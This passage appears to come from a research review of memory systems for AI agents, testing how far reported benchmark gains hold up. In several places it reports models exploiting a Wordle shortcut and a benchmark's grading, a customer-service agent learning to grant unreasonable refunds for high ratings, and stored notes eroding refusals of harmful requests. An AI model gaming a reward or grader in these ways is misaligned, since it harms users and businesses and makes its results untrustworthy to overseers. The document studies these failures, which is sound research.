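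Two of the five models never used the shortcut in this set-up. The other three, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 20 runs each. They often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they first used the shortcut. Once a model had used it, it almost certainly used it again, and at a much higher rate than the average over all games. Since every game has a new secret word, a test on new words would not distinguish knowledge of the shortcut from skill at Wordle.

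Roth and colleagues call the behaviour "addictive", which suggests the first use caused the later ones. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't include runs in which they cleared the memory between games. The pattern could arise without any influence from one game on the next. Suppose that in half of the runs the model uses the shortcut in 80% of games, and in the other half it never does. The average rate would be 40%, but the rate after a first use would be 80%, because only the runs with an 80% rate have a first use. Games after a first use also come later in the run, so anything else that makes the shortcut more attractive over time would add to the difference.

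There is some direct evidence that memory played a part. In its written reasoning during one run, Gemini mentioned a file that had helped in the previous game and considered the same approach for the new one, which it could not have done without a record of that game. Memory isn't necessary for the behaviour, though, because models also used shortcuts in other, single-game experiments by Roth and colleagues. Memory probably made shortcuts easier to repeat by sparing the model a new search. Measuring this effect would require clearing the memory after the first use of a shortcut in some runs and keeping it in others.

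### Notes that mostly add caution

Caution can improve results on one dataset and worsen them on another. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that have no proper answer, for example because they rest on a false premise or concern something that doesn't exist. A good response is to decline or ask for clarification.

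The researchers tested four existing memory systems with two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, which could search Wikipedia. Each system wrote notes on 200 training questions from one dataset. The notes were then frozen, and the model received at most two of them with each test question. Each test set had 400 questions, half of them unanswerable. The joint score weighted accuracy on answerable questions at 0.7 and the share of acceptable responses on unanswerable ones at 0.3, so a system that declined every question would get 30 points out of 100.

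Even on the dataset they came from, the notes had modest effects. With DeepSeek, acceptable responses rose by 11.27 points, accuracy fell by 2.14, and the joint score rose by 1.88, averaged over the four systems and two datasets. With Qwen, acceptable responses rose by 2.93 points, accuracy fell by 2.54, and the joint score fell by 0.90.

Tan and colleagues then used the notes on other datasets. The two sources of notes can be compared on the same test questions for KUQ, a crowdsourced dataset, and UAQFact, a dataset built from a database of facts. The table gives the change in the joint score relative to no notes, averaged over the four systems.

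| Model and test set | Notes from the same dataset | Notes from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, KUQ | +3.7 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek, UAQFact | +0.1 | −1.6 |
| Qwen, KUQ | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Qwen, UAQFact | −1.0 | −0.8 |

In three of the four rows, the notes did worse when tested on a dataset other than their source. Including a third dataset, RefuNQ, which the researchers used only for testing, there were 32 combinations of model, memory system, source and test set. The joint score rose in 17 and fell in 15. Acceptable responses rose in 26 of the 32, while accuracy fell in 21, so a general tendency to decline transferred much better than the ability to tell when declining was right.

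A fixed hint written by people had a similar effect. On KUQ, it raised DeepSeek's joint score from 41.55 to 49.47, a larger gain than any of the four memory systems produced. On UAQFact, it lowered the score from 64.63 to 61.92 because accuracy on answerable questions fell by 13 points. Without help, the model had responded acceptably to only 19.5% of the unanswerable questions in KUQ but 65.3% of those in UAQFact, so extra caution could improve its score less on UAQFact. On a benchmark with only answerable questions, declining to answer could only lower the score.

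Poor transfer doesn't prove that the notes contained dataset artifacts. KUQ has six categories of unanswerable question and UAQFact has three types, so a sound method for one kind might not apply to another. The notes seem to depend more on the dataset than on the model that wrote them. When each model used the notes the other had written on KUQ, the joint score on KUQ was higher than without notes in six of eight cases.

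### What the score leaves out

A benchmark may also leave out something its users care about, and notes that raise the score can then make that thing worse. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-improvement that leads to unintended and undesirable results "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested its behaviour every ten. The behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, and it then began treating refunds as a way to get high ratings. The customer was in effect the grader, and the agent's note exploited a quirk that works on many new customers at the company's expense.

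Shao and colleagues also gave leading models 40 hand-written histories in which a questionable action had earned good feedback. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the history against the interests of users or businesses in more than 60% of cases. Without a history, no model acted against those interests. This shows that models will act on such records, but not how often they would write such records themselves.

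Notes from ordinary work can also have side effects. In the same study, a coding agent wrote down strategies during three rounds of a software-repair benchmark. With these notes in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a longer prompt could explain this kind of decline. On harmful web-browsing tasks, GPT-4o behaved unsafely 37% of the time without notes, 51% with notes from harmless tasks, and 38% with extra instructions of the same length instead, so the content of the notes was responsible. *MemEvoBench* (2026) also found that attacks on agents were much less successful without memory, although its designers had constructed the memory themselves.

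Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the notes, which contain directions for completing tasks but nothing about when to refuse. A benchmark of harmless tasks never rewards refusal, so "always carry on" is an artifact of the dataset, just as extra caution can be when half of the questions are unanswerable.

*TAME* (2026) expresses the problem as a rule for storing strategies. After question q, the system adds a strategy s to its memory M only if the task reward R exceeds a threshold δ:

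```
Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {(q, s) : R > δ}
```

This rule does not account for safety or privacy. *TAME* defines memory misevolution as a period in which expected task reward rises or holds steady while expected trustworthiness falls. To measure it, the researchers built Trust-Memevo, a benchmark in which a system writes notes on ordinary science, mathematics or tool-use tasks. They then froze the notes and tested the system on separate questions about safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness. They tested several systems, including Dynamic Cheatsheet. The table shows the share of Dynamic Cheatsheet's responses that met the standards before the tasks and after the last dataset in each field.

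| Field | Qwen3-32B, before → after | GPT-5.2, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 78.4% → 69.1% | 76.0% → 74.0% |
| Mathematics | 34.2% → 34.0% | 35.3% → 36.0% |
| Tool use | 64.5% → 50.3% | 71.1% → 60.7% |

Dynamic Cheatsheet's notes harmed both accuracy and trustworthiness, so these results don't suggest a trade-off between the two. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered Qwen's accuracy from 42.2% to 34.9% and GPT-5.2's from 63.1% to 44.0%, compared with using no memory. The dimensions of trustworthiness moved in different directions. In science with Qwen, robustness fell from 78.8% to 52.4%, while safety rose slightly, from 87.5% to 88.6%.

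Useful warnings may also disappear because they seldom improve a score. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a note against running users' code outside a protected environment. Such a note is irrelevant to most questions, so a memory that keeps whatever helps most often will gradually drop it. The use counter in Dynamic Cheatsheet could have this effect if the curator relied on it to decide what to cut.

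Selecting for a score doesn't always make behaviour worse. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a system repeatedly rewrote an agent's program and selected versions by a numerical grade. The researchers then tested three successive versions on 38 programming problems of a kind not used in the selection. The share of problems on which the agent exploited the grading fell from 55% to 39% and then to 32%. The system changed the agent's program, not its notes, and the experiment doesn't identify which changes reduced the exploitation.

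## What the Dynamic Cheatsheet results show

Suzgun and colleagues tested Dynamic Cheatsheet mainly on two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. In their headline results, which use a plain prompt as the baseline, Claude went from 23.3% to 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, and GPT-4o went from 10% to 99% on the Game of 24. They also ran a control with a longer prompt and an empty memory. Compared with that control, Claude's gain is half as large, while GPT-4o's hardly shrinks.

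### The plain prompt and the empty memory

The plain prompt is a request for an answer in a specified format. The prompt that accompanies the notes is about a page long and includes instructions to plan an approach, explain the steps, check intermediate calculations and write Python code for computational tasks. It also includes an instruction to write "EXECUTE CODE!" after the code. The program that Suzgun and colleagues released runs code only if it finds this phrase, which is missing from the plain prompt. A model with the plain prompt therefore had to do its arithmetic in text instead of running code, as a model with notes could.

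For the empty-memory control, the researchers kept the long prompt and put "(empty cheatsheet)" where the notes would go. For another control, they skipped the curator and pasted the three most similar earlier questions into the prompt, each with the model's full output. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each case. DC-Cu rewrites the notes after each answer, and DC-RS fetches similar questions and rewrites the notes before each answer.

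| Task (questions) | Model | Plain prompt | Empty memory | Past outputs pasted in | DC-Cu | DC-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | Claude | 23.3 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 20.0 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | Claude | 6.7 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| | GPT-4o | 6.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2020–24 (133) | Claude | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
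| | GPT-4o | 9.8 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 20.3 | 24.8 |
| Game of 24 (100) | Claude | 12.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| | GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Equation balancer (250) | Claude | 44.8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 100 | 97.8 |
| | GPT-4o | 50.0 | 88.0 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (198) | Claude | 59.6 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 57.1 | 57.1 | 55.1 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Comparing with the empty memory instead of the plain prompt can also make the notes look better. On 250 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Claude scored 61.2% with the plain prompt, but the long prompt with an empty memory lowered its score to 57.2%. DC-RS scored 67.6%, which is 10.4 points above the empty memory and 6.4 above the plain prompt. GPT-4o's notes lowered its score on the same questions, from 51.6% with the empty memory to 44.0% with DC-Cu.

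### AIME

Claude solved 7 of the 30 questions on the 2024 AIME with the plain prompt, 11 with the empty memory and 15 with DC-Cu. The long prompt accounts for four of the eight extra questions, and the notes account for the other four. A difference of four questions could easily be luck. If the two runs were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gain from the notes would be

```
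13.3 ± 100 × 1.96 × √(0.367 × 0.633/30 + 0.5 × 0.5/30) = 13.3 ± 24.8 points
```

which extends from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 38. This is probably too wide, because both runs answered the same questions and a question-by-question comparison would be more precise. The totals don't allow such a comparison, but they do limit how strong the evidence can be. At best, the notes fixed four answers and spoiled none. If the notes made no difference and chance decided each of the four changes, all four would still go the same way one time in eight.

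The next table applies the same formula to other results. It uses the better of the two variants in each case, which makes the notes look slightly better than they are.

| Notes compared with the empty memory | Extra questions solved | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, AIME 2024 | 4 of 30 | 13.3 | −12 to +38 |
| Claude, AIME 2020–24 | 14 of 133 | 10.5 | −1 to +22 |
| GPT-4o, AIME 2020–24 | 1 of 133 | 0.7 | −10 to +11 |
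| Claude, GPQA-Diamond | 17 of 198 | 8.6 | −1 to +18 |
| Claude, equation balancer | 109 of 250 | 43.6 | +37 to +50 |
| GPT-4o, Game of 24 | 80 of 100 | 80.0 | +72 to +88 |

On the larger AIME set, memory seems to have helped Claude, but the curator seems to have contributed little. Claude solved 40 of the 133 questions with the empty memory, 52 when it read its raw past outputs, and 54 with DC-RS, so most of the benefit apparently came from seeing earlier attempts at similar problems. GPT-4o solved 32 with the empty memory, 33 with DC-RS, and 27 with DC-Cu.

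A longer prompt alone doesn't explain the benefit. When Suzgun and colleagues gave the models the complete history of earlier questions and outputs, Claude scored 26.7% on the 2024 AIME and GPT-4o scored 13.3%, whereas both scored 36.7% with an empty memory.

Extra computation doesn't explain Claude's result either, at least when spent on repeated attempts. Claude used an average of 494 tokens with the empty memory and 1,831 with DC-Cu. Three attempts with the empty memory would use about 1,480 tokens, and taking the most common of the three answers gave 33.3%, one fewer correct answer than a single attempt.

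*Dynamic Ledger*, a Stanford course project by Gu, Liu and Yen-Ko, raises doubt about how much GPT-4o could gain from any notes on AIME. For each question from 2021 to 2025, they gave the model an ideal note, a strategy derived from that question's published solution. It scored only 22.5%, about the same as with an empty memory on the overlapping 2020–24 set. When they mixed the right strategy with 50 for unrelated problems, the score fell to 15.8%. GPT-4o's main difficulty may have been carrying out a strategy, which it must do itself even with a good note.

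### The two arithmetic games

The Game of 24 provides the clearest evidence that notes can hold a transferable procedure. Suzgun and colleagues report that GPT-4o wrote a brute-force solver in Python early in the series, stored it and reused it on the later puzzles. Stored answers can't plausibly account for the result. In the mixture formula, with 19% accuracy on new puzzles and perfect recall of old ones, a score of 99% requires

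```
r × 100% + (1 − r) × 19% = 99%,  so r = 80/81
```

A model could score high by reusing stored answers only if nearly every puzzle repeated an earlier one. Claude had the same 100 puzzles, so it would have had the same chance to reuse answers, but DC-RS raised its score only from 10% to 14%. Claude kept doing the arithmetic by hand and never stored a general solver.

GPT-4o wrote the solver itself, so it could already write and run one when it was scoring 19% with an empty memory. The notes probably helped by making it use a solver regularly instead of occasionally. A sentence in the prompt recommending brute force might have had a similar effect, but none of the controls included one.

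Pasting in past outputs lowered GPT-4o's score on the Game of 24 from 19% to 6%, but raised it from 88% to 100% on the equation balancer. The quality of the old outputs would explain the difference. Most of the old Game of 24 outputs are failed attempts, and models tend to imitate what they read. On the equation balancer, most old outputs are correct, and many presumably contain code that works on the next equation. A curator is most useful on tasks like the Game of 24, where it has to pick a rare good method out of many bad attempts.

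Claude's results on the balancer fit this account less well. It got 56.4% right with an empty memory and only 60.4% with past outputs, but 100% with DC-Cu. Its correct outputs may have relied on hand calculation and so contained little it could copy.

The long prompt accounts for most of GPT-4o's gain on the balancer. Of the 50-point gain, 38 points came with the empty memory and 12 with the notes. Gu and colleagues, who were mentored by Mirac Suzgun, first author of *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, ran the balancer again with GPT-4o and got 47.2% with the plain prompt, 83.2% with the empty memory, 94.4% with past outputs, 94.4% with DC-Cu and 94.0% with DC-RS. Each score is three to six points below the original, but the pattern is the same, and curated notes again do no better than raw past outputs. Their AIME table is less useful as a replication because four of its five scores for the original methods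 match the published ones to the decimal and may be copies.

### GPQA-Diamond

GPQA-Diamond is a difficult subset of GPQA with 198 multiple-choice questions. Claude answered 119 correctly with the empty memory, 126 with past outputs pasted in, and 136 with DC-RS. At least four things could have produced the gain:

- The notes held a fact or formula that several questions needed.
- They held the answer to a near-duplicate.
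- They held a method for that kind of problem.
- The curator, which reads the new question in DC-RS, partly solved it before the generator started.

DC-Cu, whose curator is never given the upcoming question, answered 121 correctly, only two more than the empty memory. General advice accumulated over the series therefore seems to have helped very little, and the benefit depended on material chosen for each question. Pasting in similar questions added seven correct answers without any second pass over the problem. The other ten came with the curator, which may have summarised the old outputs well or worked on the new question.

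The effects of facts, near-duplicates and methods remain impossible to separate, since all three help when an earlier question resembles the new one. Suzgun and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers on GPQA-Diamond often cluster among questions with similar embeddings, and any of the three could carry over between questions in a cluster. On the MMLU-Pro questions, Claude stored compact "reference guides" to engineering and physics, which suggests that facts played a part there. GPT-4o gained nothing on GPQA-Diamond from DC-RS, and the researchers suspect that unsuitable retrieved examples confused it.

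### What the notes contain

The curator's prompt tells the model to discard "highly problem-specific details", but it also permits worked solutions and sets aside a section for specialised knowledge and theorems. A curator can therefore follow the prompt and still store answers, as GPT-4o did when it stored the answer to 6 8 8 12.

Suzgun and colleagues also print two entries from Claude's notes after 20 questions of the 2024 AIME under DC-Cu. One gives advice on analysing problems, such as breaking a problem into manageable parts and considering a computational approach when an analytical one is complex. The other lists ways to verify a solution. Neither contains an answer, a theorem or any code. The only signs of particular questions are a few remarks about grids and colouring. Almost all of this advice could have been written before the exam, and some of it repeats the long prompt. If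 these entries account for Claude's gain, the same text in a fixed prompt should help about as much.

The first entry has a use count of 20, which should mean it helped solve 20 problems. Claude got 15 of the 30 questions right in the scored run. If the excerpt comes from that run, at least five of the 20 uses ended in a wrong answer. The released program leaves the counting to the model, so a high count is weak evidence that a note works.

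In the Game of 24, GPT-4o's notes barely changed between puzzles after the first few puzzles, as one would expect if they were built around a single solver. This isn't conclusive, because the measure compares the wording of consecutive versions, and long notes that gained one short answer per puzzle would also look stable.

The system's designers chose the excerpts, so readers can't tell from them what the rest of the notes contain, but the released logs could show this. For each question, the program that Suzgun and colleagues published records the notes before and after, the model's output and the correct answer. Researchers could search the notes that Claude read before each GPQA-Diamond question for an earlier question with the same answer, and check whether the 17 extra successes depended on such matches.

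### What the design excludes and what it leaves untested

The experimental design protects against the worst forms of memorisation. The system is not told the correct answers or whether its own were right, so it can't eliminate wrong options or learn which phrases earn marks. It goes through each benchmark once, in shuffled order, so every question is new unless the dataset contains duplicates.

The scores are therefore better evidence of transfer than scores from repeated passes with feedback, such as MemRL's on HLE. But they only measure transfer within a benchmark. Suzgun and colleagues did not freeze the finished notes and test them on a separate set of tasks, so we can't tell from the scores whether the notes contain a useful method or a regularity of one dataset. They also don't report the number of near-duplicates.

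The conference version, published in March 2026, has the same table of scores as the 2025 preprint. It adds that the researchers couldn't repeat the runs for every setting because of the experiments' cost and scale, so they report no error bars. They put the total cost at about $100 and say that some preliminary repeats showed consistent trends. A few small discrepancies remain, but they don't affect the main comparisons. The text gives GPT-4o's DC-RS score on GPQA-Diamond as 58.1%, which is the table's figure for DC-Cu, and its full-history score on the 2024 AIME as 6.7%, where the table has 13.3%. Claude's 97.8% on the equation balancer isn't possible with 250 questions, since 244 correct answers would be 97.6% and 245 would be 98.0%.

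### Newer and stronger models

Suzgun and colleagues argue that weak models gain little because they produce too few correct solutions to learn from. GPT-4o-mini fits this explanation. It scored 20.0% on the 2024 AIME with an empty memory and 13.3% with either kind of notes. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 41.9% to 49.0% with DC-RS.

The researchers also saw minimal or inconsistent gains with DeepSeek R1 and o1, two models designed for reasoning. They attribute this to long-winded solutions and the models' limited ability. The second explanation is hard to accept because both models were better than GPT-4o at competition mathematics, and they may instead have had less to gain.

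Later tests give mixed results. *Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that DC-Cu raised Qwen3-32B's score on 916 mathematics problems from 18.1% to 22.5%, but Granite-4.2-30B's by only 0.7 points. On 226 physics problems, both models did slightly worse with DC-Cu than without memory. When Gu and colleagues tested GPT-5 on recognising sensitive information, it scored 87.0% both without notes and with DC-RS, and 84.0% with DC-Cu. *TAME* reports a 19-point loss for GPT-5.2 on GPQA.

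In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran DC-RS through a stream of tasks with two models. For Qwen3-8B, they also tested the final notes on held-out tasks from the same benchmarks, a separate test set that the original experiments lacked. Each table cell shows the percentage without memory and then with DC-RS.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, stream | Qwen3-8B, held-out tasks | MiniMax-M2.7, stream |
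|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 81.8 → 84.8 | 75.0 → 75.0 | 95.0 → 91.7 |
| MATH500 | 68.6 → 68.0 | 67.5 → 61.8 | 81.4 → 75.6 |
| APIBench (calls to software libraries) | 64.5 → 71.4 | 67.8 → 67.5 | 52.7 → 62.0 |
| MMLU-Pro engineering | 50.3 → 51.5 | 50.0 → 51.0 | 60.1 → 63.3 |
| MMLU-Pro physics | 65.6 → 65.5 | 69.0 → 65.9 | 74.6 → 82.3 |

Qwen's largest gain in the stream, 6.9 points on APIBench, disappears on the held-out tasks. The benefit seems confined to closely related tasks, but the held-out test also puts DC-RS at a disadvantage. DC-RS normally rewrites its notes for each question, so its final notes suit the last question of the stream. When this implementation fails to extract new notes from the curator's reply, it stores the retrieved history instead, which Dong and colleagues say can make the final memory long and less reliable. With DC-RS, Qwen used about 36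 times as many tokens as it did without memory.

MiniMax-M2.7 had the higher score without memory on four of the five benchmarks. Its scores fell with memory in mathematics and programming, where it was already strong, and rose on the other three.

A different memory system provides the most direct comparison of weaker and stronger models. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 99 bug-fixing tasks. The memory was a fixed pool of 300 earlier runs. A model had condensed each run into a document of about 270 tokens describing how the agent located, understood and fixed the fault, and how it checked the fix. At the start of each task, the agent received the document that seemed most relevant. If one of the agent's own checks failed, the full system also showed it the old edits once. In another condition, the researchers skipped the search and supplied a document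 from the run that the benchmark marks as related. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed.

| Agent model | No memory | Retrieved document | Full system | Document from the marked run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 21.2 | 23.2 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 23.2 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 31.3 | 32.3 | 31.3 | 32.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 47.5 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 42.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 52.5 | 50.5 | 47.5 | 50.5 |

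The retrieved document helped the three weaker models and harmed the two stronger ones. Opus 4.8 fixed 47 bugs without it and 39 with it. Bad retrieval can't fully explain the harm, since both stronger models also did worse with the document from the marked run. Chen and colleagues suggest that a strong agent would have found the bug without help, and that the document displaces the agent's own reasoning.

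The table shows one run per model, so the individual differences are uncertain. Sonnet 4.5 without memory fixed between 23 and 26 bugs in each of three runs, so a gap of one or two bugs is meaningless, though a gap of eight is suggestive. Over three runs, Sonnet 4.5 averaged 27.6% with the full system and 24.9% without memory, but even this main result isn't statistically significant (p = 0.22). The 17% saving in computation is better supported.

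The weaker models' gains also do not show what kind of note helped them. Every marked run comes from the same code repository as its new task, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how closely the old fix resembles the correct new one. Some notes may have shown the agent how to find faults in that repository, while others may have nearly given it the answer.

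## How memory makes benchmark comparisons unequal

For a model without memory, a benchmark score is an average over separate questions. The model is in the same state for each one, so the order of the questions doesn't matter. A system that writes notes during the test is in a different state at every question. If aᵢ is its chance of answering the question in position i correctly, its expected score over n questions is

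```
stream score = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n
```

Suppose that a model's chance of answering correctly rises steadily from 70% at the first question to 90% at the last. Its stream score is 80%, the same as that of a model whose chance stays at 80% throughout. Like any score that mixes recall and transfer, this one doesn't show how well the finished notes would work on new questions.

Researchers also run such tests under very different rules. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) turns existing datasets into task streams and runs more than ten memory methods through them. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests its own memory system, Hippocam, on several benchmarks, including two streams from StreamBench, a benchmark for learning over a series of tasks. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) has each system write notes on training tasks, then freezes the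 notes before the test. The table compares these protocols with those of systems from earlier sections.

| Evaluation | Tasks that supply the notes | Feedback for writing notes | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | The scored questions | No verdicts or answers | One |
| ACE, offline | A training split | Correct answers in some runs, only signs such as whether code ran in others | Up to five over the training split, one over the test |
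| ACE, online | The scored tasks | As for ACE offline | One |
| ReasoningBank | The scored tasks | No correct answers; a model judges each attempt | One |
| Evo-Memory | The scored tasks | Right or wrong | One |
| StreamBench tasks, as Zeng and colleagues ran them | The scored tasks | Right or wrong, plus the reference answer | One, over the first 150 tasks of each stream |
| *Memory Tax* | A training split | Depends on the memory method | One over the test, with frozen notes |
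| MemRL on HLE | The scored questions | Right or wrong | Ten |

### Feedback after each task

The two StreamBench streams were DDXPlus, in which the model diagnoses a patient, and ToolBench, in which it chooses among 50 software functions. After every prediction, the system received the reference answer as well as whether the prediction was right. On ToolBench, the reference answer identifies the correct function, while feedback that a prediction was wrong eliminates only one of the 50.

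By its 150th task, a system could therefore have 149 examples with correct answers in its memory. The model without memory, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had none and averaged 69.0% over the two streams, compared with 81.7% for Hippocam, 81.3% for a system called Letta and 79.0% for one called A-Mem. (Hippocam and Letta differ by one answer in 300.) ReasoningBank, which stores strategies instead of records, scored 68.3%. This suggests that much of the gain came from having labeled examples to consult. Those examples would also help a model without a memory system if they were in its prompt.

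Zhang and colleagues include a baseline for ACE's offline runs that fills the prompt with as many training examples as it can hold. Adding these examples raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 46.0%, so any memory system's gain is 3.6 points smaller when measured against this baseline.

Right-or-wrong feedback also lets a system store only its successful attempts, whereas a system without feedback has to judge for itself which attempts succeeded. ExpRAG, one of the methods in *Evo-Memory*, saves each task with the model's attempt and later retrieves the saved tasks most similar to the new one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, its success rate on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, fell from 59% to 25% when Wei and colleagues stored failed attempts as well as successful ones. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, storing failures made little difference on ALFWorld, but the success rate on ScienceWorld,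 a simulation of school science experiments, fell from 46% to 27%.

### Notes from the test or from a training split

ACE's scores can mean quite different things in its two modes because the notes come from different tasks. In the offline mode, the system may go through the training tasks up to five times, but it meets each test task only once, after it has finished its notes. The training passes can't reveal a test answer unless the training and test sets overlap. In the online mode, the system answers each test task before updating its notes on it, so a stored answer can help only with later near-duplicates.

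Test tasks can closely resemble training tasks even when the two splits are separate. In the ALFWorld tests by Zeng and colleagues, every target task had its own game file, but some repeated the task and room layout of an earlier episode, with the objects in different places.

Letting a system keep learning during the test can affect its score more than the choice of system does. On ScienceWorld, A-Mem made 42.1% progress towards the goals with frozen notes from household tasks, compared with 48.8% for the model without memory. When it started with an empty memory and wrote notes on the science tasks during the test, it reached 73.9%. A table that listed either number only as "A-Mem" would be misleading.

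### The order and length of the stream

On DDXPlus, Hippocam answered 87.3% of the first 150 questions correctly (131) and 93.0% of the first 300 (279), so it must have got 148 of the second 150 right, or 98.7%. Some of the rise could reflect easier questions, which can't be ruled out because the researchers report no score for the plain model on the second half. But if the system was learning, its score depends on where the researchers stop the test, and two groups using the same dataset could accurately report 87% and 93%.

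Wei and colleagues also tested the effect of task order by running three methods on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, once from easy to hard and once from hard to easy. ExpRecent keeps condensed records of recent tasks, ExpRAG retrieves similar ones, and ReMem also lets the model discard unhelpful records while it works. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Method | ALFWorld, easy first | ALFWorld, hard first | ScienceWorld, easy first | ScienceWorld, hard first |
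|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpRecent | 66 | 72 | 48 | 47 |
| ExpRAG | 77 | 87 | 37 | 51 |
| ReMem | 91 | 94 | 63 | 68 |

Averaged over the two benchmarks, ExpRAG scores 57% with easy tasks first and 69% with hard tasks first, while ReMem scores 77% and 81%. Task order can even change the ranking. On ScienceWorld, ExpRecent beats ExpRAG by 11 points when easy tasks come first but trails it by 4 when hard tasks come first.

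ALFWorld has 134 tasks and ScienceWorld has 90. Treating the runs as independent samples gives ExpRAG's average difference of 12 points a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, and ReMem's difference of 4 points a margin of about 8. The order therefore probably affected ExpRAG, but ReMem's difference could easily be chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that successes on hard tasks help more with later tasks than successes on easy ones. Another possibility is that reversing the order changed which similar tasks came first. Running several random orders at each level of difficulty would help distinguish these explanations.

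In their other experiments, Wei and colleagues give every method the same order, as Zhang and colleagues do in ACE's online tests. This makes the comparison within each paper fairer, but scores from two papers still aren't comparable, because each paper may use a different order, and an order may happen to suit one method.

### Extra attempts and extra computation

Retries raise a score most when researchers count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 92% (1 − 0.6⁵), so such a score shouldn't be compared with one based on a single attempt.

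Extra attempts can help even when only one of them counts. Ouyang and colleagues tested an extended version of ReasoningBank that attempts each task five times and compares the attempts to write better notes. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, this raised the success rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.8% to 51.8%, compared with 40.5% for the agent without memory. The gains with two other models were 2.4 and 2.5 points. Better notes may well explain these gains, but the extended version also did about five times as much work on each task as the original.

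Ouyang and colleagues report that agents with ReasoningBank need fewer steps per task, 8.3 instead of 9.7 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A count of steps on a website doesn't include the model calls that judge the attempt and write the notes. Token counts are more complete, and those from He and colleagues include the tokens used to build the notes, spread over the test tasks. On BigCodeBench, a small model without memory used about 600 tokens per task and solved 16.9% of the tasks. With G-Memory, which organises past work in a graph, it solved 20.3% but used about 62,900 tokens per task, enough for about a hundred attempts without memory.

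The amount of text a system reads from memory also affects its score. On LongMemEval, a set of questions about past conversations, He and colleagues found that A-Mem answered 73% correctly when it retrieved five notes per question and 84% when it retrieved fifteen. Two papers could therefore report these different scores for the same method.

The choice of baseline can change the apparent gain just as much. In *Evo-Memory*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ReMem completed an average of 78% of tasks across four interactive benchmarks, compared with 24% for the plain baseline. With ReAct, a standard prompting method that alternates reasoning and acting, the model completed 57% without storing anything between tasks. ReMem's advantage is 54 points over the plain baseline but 21 over ReAct. ReAct is the more informative comparison because ReMem also has the model reason between actions.

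### Simple retrieval as a baseline

A memory system does two things: it keeps records of past tasks, and it turns them into notes. Comparing it with a model that has no records at all can't show whether the notes were worth writing. He and colleagues therefore compare memory systems with simple retrieval, which searches the raw records and puts the most relevant ones into the prompt. They define the memory benefit as the gain on tasks that simple retrieval fails, and the memory tax as the loss on tasks that it solves:

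```
memory score − retrieval score = memory benefit − memory tax
```

One set of experiments tested the model Qwen3.5-4B on six agent benchmarks. Each system accumulated experience on a training split, and its memory stayed frozen during the test. For simple retrieval, the agent received the full records of the two training tasks whose descriptions were most similar to the new task. The four memory methods were ReasoningBank; Memp, which writes step-by-step workflows; G-Memory, which supplies condensed records and general insights; and SkillPro, which maintains a pool of skills and selects one at each step.

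The table shows the results on the two tool-use benchmarks, with tokens per task in thousands. AppWorld has 585 test tasks, and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, has 100.

| Method | AppWorld, % solved | AppWorld, tokens | τ²-Bench, % solved | τ²-Bench, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 12.5 | 278 | 61.0 | 154 |
| Simple retrieval | 22.6 | 340 | 69.0 | 395 |
| ReasoningBank | 14.3 | 384 | 51.0 | 382 |
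| Memp | 14.3 | 317 | 62.0 | 396 |
| G-Memory | 22.6 | 389 | 78.0 | 424 |
| SkillPro | 10.7 | 662 | 55.0 | 1,334 |

Three of the four memory methods did worse than simple retrieval on both benchmarks. The fourth, G-Memory, matched it on AppWorld and beat it on τ²-Bench by nine tasks out of 100, which could be luck. ReasoningBank's results on AppWorld show why the baseline matters. A paper that compared it only with no memory would report a modest gain of 1.8 points, but it scored 8.3 points below simple retrieval.

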